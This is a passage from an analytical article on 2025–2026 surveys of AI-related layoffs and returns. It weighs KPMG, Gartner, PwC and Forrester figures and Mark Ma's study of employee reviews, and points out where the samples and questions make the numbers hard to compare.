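By contrast, in KPMG's earlier survey, from the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives worldwide said they planned to cut staff in some areas over the next two to five years because of AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported that about 80% of large companies testing or using AI agents and other automation had reduced their workforce.

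| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, early 2026 | 100 US chief executives | Will AI investment reduce your workforce this year? | 9% yes |
| KPMG, summer 2025 | Chief executives worldwide | Do you plan AI-related cuts in some areas within two to five years? | 35% yes |
| Finance-chief survey | 734 US finance executives | Which roles will AI replace? | 44% named some |
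| Gartner | 350 executives at companies already using or testing automation | Have you had workforce reductions? | About 80% yes |

The questions are paraphrased here, but they differ enough that one company could give answers that seem contradictory. Suppose a bank with 10,000 employees dismisses 200 clerks because of AI and hires 250 engineers to work with it. In 2026, KPMG would count the bank among the companies hiring more because of AI. In KPMG's 2025 survey, the bank would be among the 35% reporting reductions in some areas. Its finance chief would name clerks as a role AI replaces but report that AI had raised the bank's total employment by 0.5%. Challenger, Gray & Christmas would record 200 job cuts attributed to AI.

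The choice of companies matters just as much. Gartner included only companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were already testing or using the technology, so its 80% figure doesn't cover the many firms that had barely started. The time frame explains some of the remaining difference, because an executive can more easily imagine a reduction "in some areas" by 2030 than name the people who will leave this year.

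KPMG's 55% is harder to reconcile with the view of finance chiefs at large firms, who expected AI to reduce employment. Companies also hire to replace people who leave, so expecting to hire more people doesn't necessarily mean expecting a larger workforce. Chief executives also have more reason than finance chiefs to present AI as a source of growth. Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG's American firm, told Axios that most companies were not realising a return on their AI and could not yet see one, partly because changing long-established processes takes time.

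### Did companies with higher returns cut more staff?

Gartner's survey comes closest to testing the February argument, because Gartner asked the same companies about job cuts and returns. Companies reporting higher returns from automation were about as likely to have cut staff as those reporting modest or negative returns. Helen Poitevin, the analyst who presented the results, concluded that reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return".

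Companies with weak returns from AI cut jobs about as often as the others. If that result holds more widely, a layoff doesn't show that a company's AI is working, and weak returns don't rule out that it cut jobs because of AI.

This resembles the k = 1 case in the earlier calculation, where companies with and without savings from AI are equally likely to announce AI-attributed cuts. But Gartner's sample could hardly have shown a high k. If 80% of the companies with poor returns had cut staff, the ratio would have been only 1.25 even if every company with good returns had done the same. When almost every company has cut jobs, the size of the cuts would be more informative than whether a company made any, and Gartner's published comparison covers only how common they were.

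Poitevin thought most of the cuts were small, describing them in Angelo (2026), *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". A company that eliminated 30 of its 20,000 jobs would count the same as Block in the 80% rate. It is also unclear how many of the cuts were related to AI. Angelo writes in one place that many companies reduced their workforce irrespective of AI adoption, and in another that they cut jobs because of automation. Large companies reduce staff somewhere in most years, so an 80% rate is less surprising if it includes cuts made for any reason.

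Gartner collected the answers in the third quarter of 2025, before Amazon's October layoffs and PwC's fieldwork. The answers therefore could not reflect the results of the cuts made in spring 2026, although the survey's publication that May made it look as if they did. The survey also covered older kinds of automation, such as software that follows fixed rules to copy data between systems.

Similar rates of job cuts at companies with good and poor returns don't establish that the cuts failed to improve returns, either. The rates could be similar because companies with poor returns cut staff to make up for them, while companies with good returns cut staff because the software worked. To tell these cases apart, Gartner would have needed to know whether the cuts or the returns came first.

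Gartner recommends what it calls "people amplification", which means investing in employees' skills and in new roles so that people can guide the automated systems. According to Angelo, the companies with the highest gains had taken this approach. But as with PwC's AI foundations, a well-run company may do this and also profit from AI for other reasons. Gartner also sells advice on how to do it. Gartner forecasts that automation will create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 or 2029, but the survey offers little support for this because most of that work doesn't exist yet.

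### Mark Ma's research on layoffs and employee morale

In August, Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argued in Fortune that layoffs made in the name of AI are self-defeating because they turn the remaining employees against the technology. Ma and his colleagues had studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, along with financial reports and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor.

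The underlying paper appears to be *Tracking Artificial Intelligence Sentiment in the US Labor Market* (April 2026), which Ma wrote with Yuye Ding, Jun Wu and Yucheng Yang. Ma described the same project in June in the Miami Herald article *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, which gives the number of firms as more than 3,200.

The 90% in the headline of Ma's article appears to be the four-country survey's result. Ma's own findings concern what happened around the layoffs.

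#### Investment and layoffs

Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts rose together over the five years. Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence and that companies cut staff as a strategy to show a return on their AI spending. That may be true of many companies, but after ChatGPT appeared, companies began to mention AI in connection with almost everything, so both kinds of announcement would have risen even if different companies had made them for unrelated reasons.

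Ma observed that some companies laid people off before they invested, in order to free up capital. That order supports the explanation that they cut staff to fund AI spending.

#### Share prices

Shares barely moved on average when companies announced AI-related layoffs, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. Block's jump was an exception. AllMind's *Why AI layoffs aren't paying off for stocks* summarises a simpler CNBC tally of 23 large companies. By 15 May, 13 of them were trading lower than before they announced AI-linked layoffs.

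The tally is too small to show that investors dislike such layoffs. If each company's shares had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of 13 or more of the 23 falling. The companies also announced their layoffs on different dates, and a share price weeks later reflects much besides the layoffs.

Ma's average is better evidence, but a reaction near zero has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought the savings and the hidden costs were about equal, as Ma suggests. They may already have expected the layoffs. Or they may have welcomed the savings but taken the announcement as a sign of weak sales. Still, the result undermines the belief that mentioning AI reliably lifts a company's shares.

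#### Employee reviews

Ma and his colleagues found that employees wrote much more negatively about AI than about their employers in general. Comments about job security were the most negative. Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative when companies announced layoffs that they attributed to AI. This is the most convincing finding because the team observed the change around a particular event.

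Ma's next conclusion, that hostility to AI lowers productivity, is less well supported. Firms whose employees wrote more positively about AI tended to be more productive, but the causation could run the other way. Some employees complained that AI didn't make them more productive or that they had received no proper training. If they were right, bad tools and poor training lowered productivity, and employees were merely reporting the problem in their reviews. Poor sales could also lower a company's productivity, lead it to dismiss staff and upset those who remain.

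Later figures give some support to this alternative. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) reports a September analysis that compared how much leaders talked about AI with how well their companies had put it to use. Where talk had outrun execution, 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, compared with 12.6% where both were strong and 7.2% at companies that led with execution. Employees apparently objected most to AI that fell short of its promises, which is a different complaint from fear of losing their jobs.

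Glassdoor's own study found that 53% of comments about AI were negative in 2026, and that a quarter of the reviews listing AI as a drawback also mentioned layoffs. According to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* (2026), 81% of comments were positive in 2019. Few employees used AI then, and those who reviewed it may often have chosen to work with it, so part of the decline probably reflects a change in who was writing reviews. Reviewers are not a random sample of employees in any year.

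Ma also analysed managers' comments about AI in about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors. The managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity. This is a reason for caution when senior executives assess their own company's AI, whether in favourable answers to PwC's and KPMG's surveys or in announcements of layoffs.

A direct test of Ma's theory would compare companies that attributed layoffs to AI with equally productive companies that used the same AI tools but made no such layoffs, and would follow both groups for several years.

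### Employers who regretted their cuts

In August 2026, news stories reported that 55% of employers regretted laying off workers for AI. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) attributes this number to Forrester. The figure seems to come from Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, a set of forecasts about the future of work that predates the large cuts of spring 2026, so it can't describe how employers felt about them.

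The 55% can hardly refer to all employers, since only those that made AI layoffs can regret them. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* cites both Forrester's research and a survey by Orgvue, which makes workforce-planning software, in which 39% of British business leaders had cut staff because of AI. If 55% of a group that size regretted the cuts, that would be about 21% of all leaders, while 18% would have made cuts without regretting them.

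"Regret" is also ambiguous. A manager may regret a layoff because the software failed, because the company dismissed the wrong people, or because the remaining staff became harder to motivate. Only the first reason would show that AI could not do the work, and none would show that the employer was dishonest about why it cut staff.

Forrester predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs, with the jobs coming back offshore or at much lower pay. This matters more for the question of returns, because companies could credit AI with savings that came from lower wages. For example, a company could dismiss 100 support agents in Ohio and hire 100 in Manila six months later. Its costs would have fallen, and its chief executive might attribute the saving to AI.

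In November, Hale (2026), in *'Their relationship with the company could be permanently altered'*, still treated rehiring as a possible and potentially costly outcome for employers whose AI didn't work out. A count of the AI-attributed cuts that employers have actually reversed would be far better evidence than employers' regret, but Forrester's figure of one-half is a forecast.

### PwC asks 351 chief executives again

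PwC resurveyed 351 of the chief executives from its main survey between 15 May and 22 June 2026 and published the results on 29 July. These results are the best evidence on whether returns improved after February, because the same people answered twice. In the follow-up, 18% reported only lower costs from AI, 4% only higher revenue and 9% both. PwC describes the total with some gain, 31%, as similar to late 2025.

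With 351 respondents, random error is about five percentage points either way. In late 2025, 39% of this group had been very or extremely confident about the next year's revenue, compared with 30% in the full survey's published global results. Weighting may account for some of that difference, but executives who were doing well may also have been more willing to answer again.

#### Two figures that don't match

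PwC says that "only about one-third" of chief executives had reported revenue gains, cost reductions or both in late 2025, but the share in the main survey was 44%. It also says that 39% of the chief executives in the follow-up reported increased revenue, decreased costs or both, although its figures for those three categories add up to 31%. Elsewhere on the same page, it describes the 39% as companies that "maintained or improved a positive AI impact".

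Both gaps would disappear if PwC had excluded companies with mixed results from the lower figures. In the main survey, 22% of chief executives said AI had raised their costs, and some of them may also have reported higher revenue. If about 11% of all companies had both higher costs and higher revenue, excluding them would reduce the 44% to one-third. In the follow-up, excluding 8% would reduce the 39% to 31%.

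This would also explain why so few companies reported only higher revenue. Their share appears to have fallen from 18% to 4%, which is hard to believe when PwC says the overall picture had hardly changed. Without the companies whose costs had risen, the earlier share would have been about 7%. PwC doesn't confirm any of this. The one-third may instead be the 351 executives' own earlier result, or it may come from the 33% that PwC's January press release gave for companies with only one of the two gains.

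If the explanation is right, the share with any gain went from 44% to 39%, and the share with a gain and no offsetting loss went from about 33% to 31%. The sample is too small to treat either change as a real decline. Comparing 44% with 31% would mix the two measures and suggest a 13-point fall that probably didn't happen.

#### Half the companies changed category

Within about eight months, 51% of the chief executives moved between reporting positive impact, no change and negative impact. PwC interprets this as AI's value moving between companies. Some of the movement must be real, since companies finish some projects, abandon others and receive new bills for software.

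But 51% is close to what chance would produce. Suppose that in both surveys 31% of answers were positive, between 10% and 16% were negative and the rest were neutral. If each executive's second answer were unrelated to the first, between 55% and 60% would have changed category. A company's answer in 2025 was therefore a poor predictor of its answer in 2026.

Much of the movement may come from executives near the boundary between categories. Someone who thinks AI has saved about 1% of costs may call that a decrease in October and "little to no change" in June. The question's time frame can also change the answers. A company that cut costs in early 2025 and kept them down might report lower costs in the first survey and no further change in the second, even though its AI was working just as well.

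This makes it hard to use such answers to tell which companies really gained from AI. The overall percentage can be stable and roughly right even when the individual answers are unreliable.

#### Why the total hardly moved

Although AI models improved quickly between the two surveys, more companies would not necessarily report gains, because a better model helps a company only once its employees use it for something that affects sales or costs. The finance-chief survey suggests that many firms were still buying subscriptions and training people. The reorganisation that the J-curve theory describes can also take longer than the eight months between the surveys.

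Gartner forecast that spending on AI agent software would grow from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026. If a company's savings from AI double but its spending on AI more than doubles, its chief executive may see no improvement in total costs. About 70% of the chief executives in PwC's follow-up said that global shocks had increased their company's costs in 2026, which would make a modest saving from AI harder to notice.

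Some of the new uses would not have affected revenue or costs by June. PwC found that 38% of chief executives had used AI since January to find and act on business opportunities that changed conditions had created. Entering a new market costs money at first, so a successful project of this kind could look like a loss for a year or more.

The follow-up covers the first months in which AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in the Challenger count. In it, 27% of chief executives reported lower costs, almost the same as the 26% in the main survey. If those layoffs had produced large savings across many companies, that share should have risen. But few companies announced AI layoffs, severance pay delays the savings, and PwC did not ask the 351 respondents whether they had cut any jobs.
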